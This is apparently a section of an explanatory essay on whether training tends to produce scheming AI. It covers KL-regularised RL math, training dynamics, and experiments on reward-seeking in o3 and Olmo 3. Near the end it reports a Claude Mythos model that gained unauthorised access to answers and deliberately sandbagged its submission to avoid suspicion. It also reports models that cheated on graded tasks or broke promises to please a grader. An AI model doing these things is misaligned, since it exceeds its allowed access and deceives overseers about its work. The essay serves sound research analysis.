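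The Gaussian process may also be least reliable for networks that can plan, which are the ones that matter most to the argument. Random weights almost never produce such networks, and the Gaussian process can describe rare networks poorly. Adding the tangent kernel, as Belrose suggested, would describe training in which the network learns no new features.

In 2026, a commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* came closer to meeting the challenge by arguing from random weights instead of a list of goals. The commenter imagined a transformer with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its weights. Some settings would presumably produce a superintelligent system, and the commenter thought it likely that only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. This argument specifies what to count, but it estimates the fraction by intuition, and Belrose had asked for a calculation.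 It also counts all floating-point settings equally, so typical weights would be far larger than those programmers use.

The post's author replied with a comparison to biology. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily because they are useful in many environments. A particular selection process can therefore be likely to produce an outcome that is rare among the possibilities. The commenter accepted that almost all the work is in understanding how training changes the initial distribution.

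### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers train a modern AI assistant in stages. They first pretrain a network to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The later stages therefore start from a particular pretrained network rather than from random weights. That network already represents concepts such as honesty, and it has been trained on many descriptions of deception.

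Alex Turner's criticism of counting arguments concerns large pretrained models with light fine-tuning, and he explicitly sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Hubinger considers deception unlikely in purely pretrained models and worries most about what happens after pretraining, which narrows the dispute somewhat. Heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks is much closer to the case that worries Hubinger than to the one Turner discusses.

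In one common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For a prompt x, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for a new distribution π that makes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

as large as possible, where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the measure of distance between distributions used earlier for Pythia. The best distribution is

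π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*). The second term is zero when π = π* and lowers the total otherwise.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, so Belrose and Pope describe this kind of training as Bayesian inference in a footnote. Suppose the starting model gives a deceptive answer one time in a million. If this answer earns the same reward as the honest ones, its probability stays at one in a million. If its reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, which brings its probability to about 2%. If β is 0.05, the factor is e²⁰ and the probability is 99.8%.

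The calculation therefore depends on how often the starting model produces deceptive answers and how much reward they earn, not on the number of possible deceptive goals. But π* is a posterior over outputs, not over weights. Many settings of the weights could match π* on every training prompt and still behave differently on other prompts, which are the ones that matter for scheming. The formula also describes an ideal optimum that a finite training run might not reach.

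Without the penalty, any model that always earns the highest reward is optimal, so the starting point and the path of training determine which one training produces. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* studies this dependence and names "rich-get-richer dynamics" as one of its main features.

A model with three strategies shows how such an effect can arise. Suppose strategies A and B always succeed and C always fails, and the model starts by using them 10%, 1% and 89% of the time. Each strategy has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Gradient ascent on the average reward raises A's score faster than B's because the model uses A more often. By the time the model uses C 1% of the time, the ratio of A to B has grown from 10:1 to about 250:1. The penalised optimum would have left it at 10:1. Training can therefore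 turn a small difference between pretrained models into a large one, even in how often they use strategies that earn the same reward.

### What reinforcement learning has favoured

Some recent experiments bear on which motives training encourages. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether it followed what its developers intended or what it believed the grader, the process that scores its answers, would reward. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two motives when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

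Researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. At an early checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a checkpoint later in training, the figures were 87% and 9%.

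A similar but less uniform trend appeared in coding style, where the documents described preferences about things like quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly on average. The average effect changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the rise does not seem to come from a general tendency to believe the documents more.

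This supports one part of the case for concern, because the training made the model more sensitive to how it would be scored. It is much weaker support for the argument that counts possible goals. Valuing reward itself is one of Carlsmith's narrow alternatives to scheming, and Hubinger thought it an unlikely outcome because reward is complicated to specify. If o3 came to value only its grader's approval, training produced a goal from a class that is small according to the strict argument. If it sought approval to protect some other goal, that would be much closer to scheming. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish these cases.

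In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this failure doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against any argument that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seeking.

The variety of the training tasks could explain the difference. A habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while attention to the grader can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when initial probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic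 scales. Training in this model can therefore reverse a large initial disadvantage, which is a problem for any argument that considers only the prior, whether it predicts scheming or the opposite.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines. It assumes nothing about how many goals are possible, because it starts from traits that researchers can measure in a model. For the same reason, it can't yet give the probability of a trait that nobody knows how to detect.

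Models have also shown some behaviour associated with scheming. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. This is strategic concealment, so it is hard to argue that networks are incapable of it. But hiding a shortcut on one task doesn't require a goal that extends beyond the task, and the case doesn't show how often training would produce such a goal.

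How far bad behaviour spreads seems to depend on the training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model often cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It did misbehave on those tests when a prompt told it to expect a grade and a grader was clearly visible. A schemer should do nearly the reverse and behave best when observed. Training apparently taught this model a habit tied to graded tasks, which is closer to Belrose and Pope's picture of habits triggered by situations than to a single goal in a slot.

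Good behaviour can also generalise. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment in which ordinary reinforcement learning included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone reduced cheating and deception elsewhere. However, a capable schemer would also try to do well on such benchmarks.
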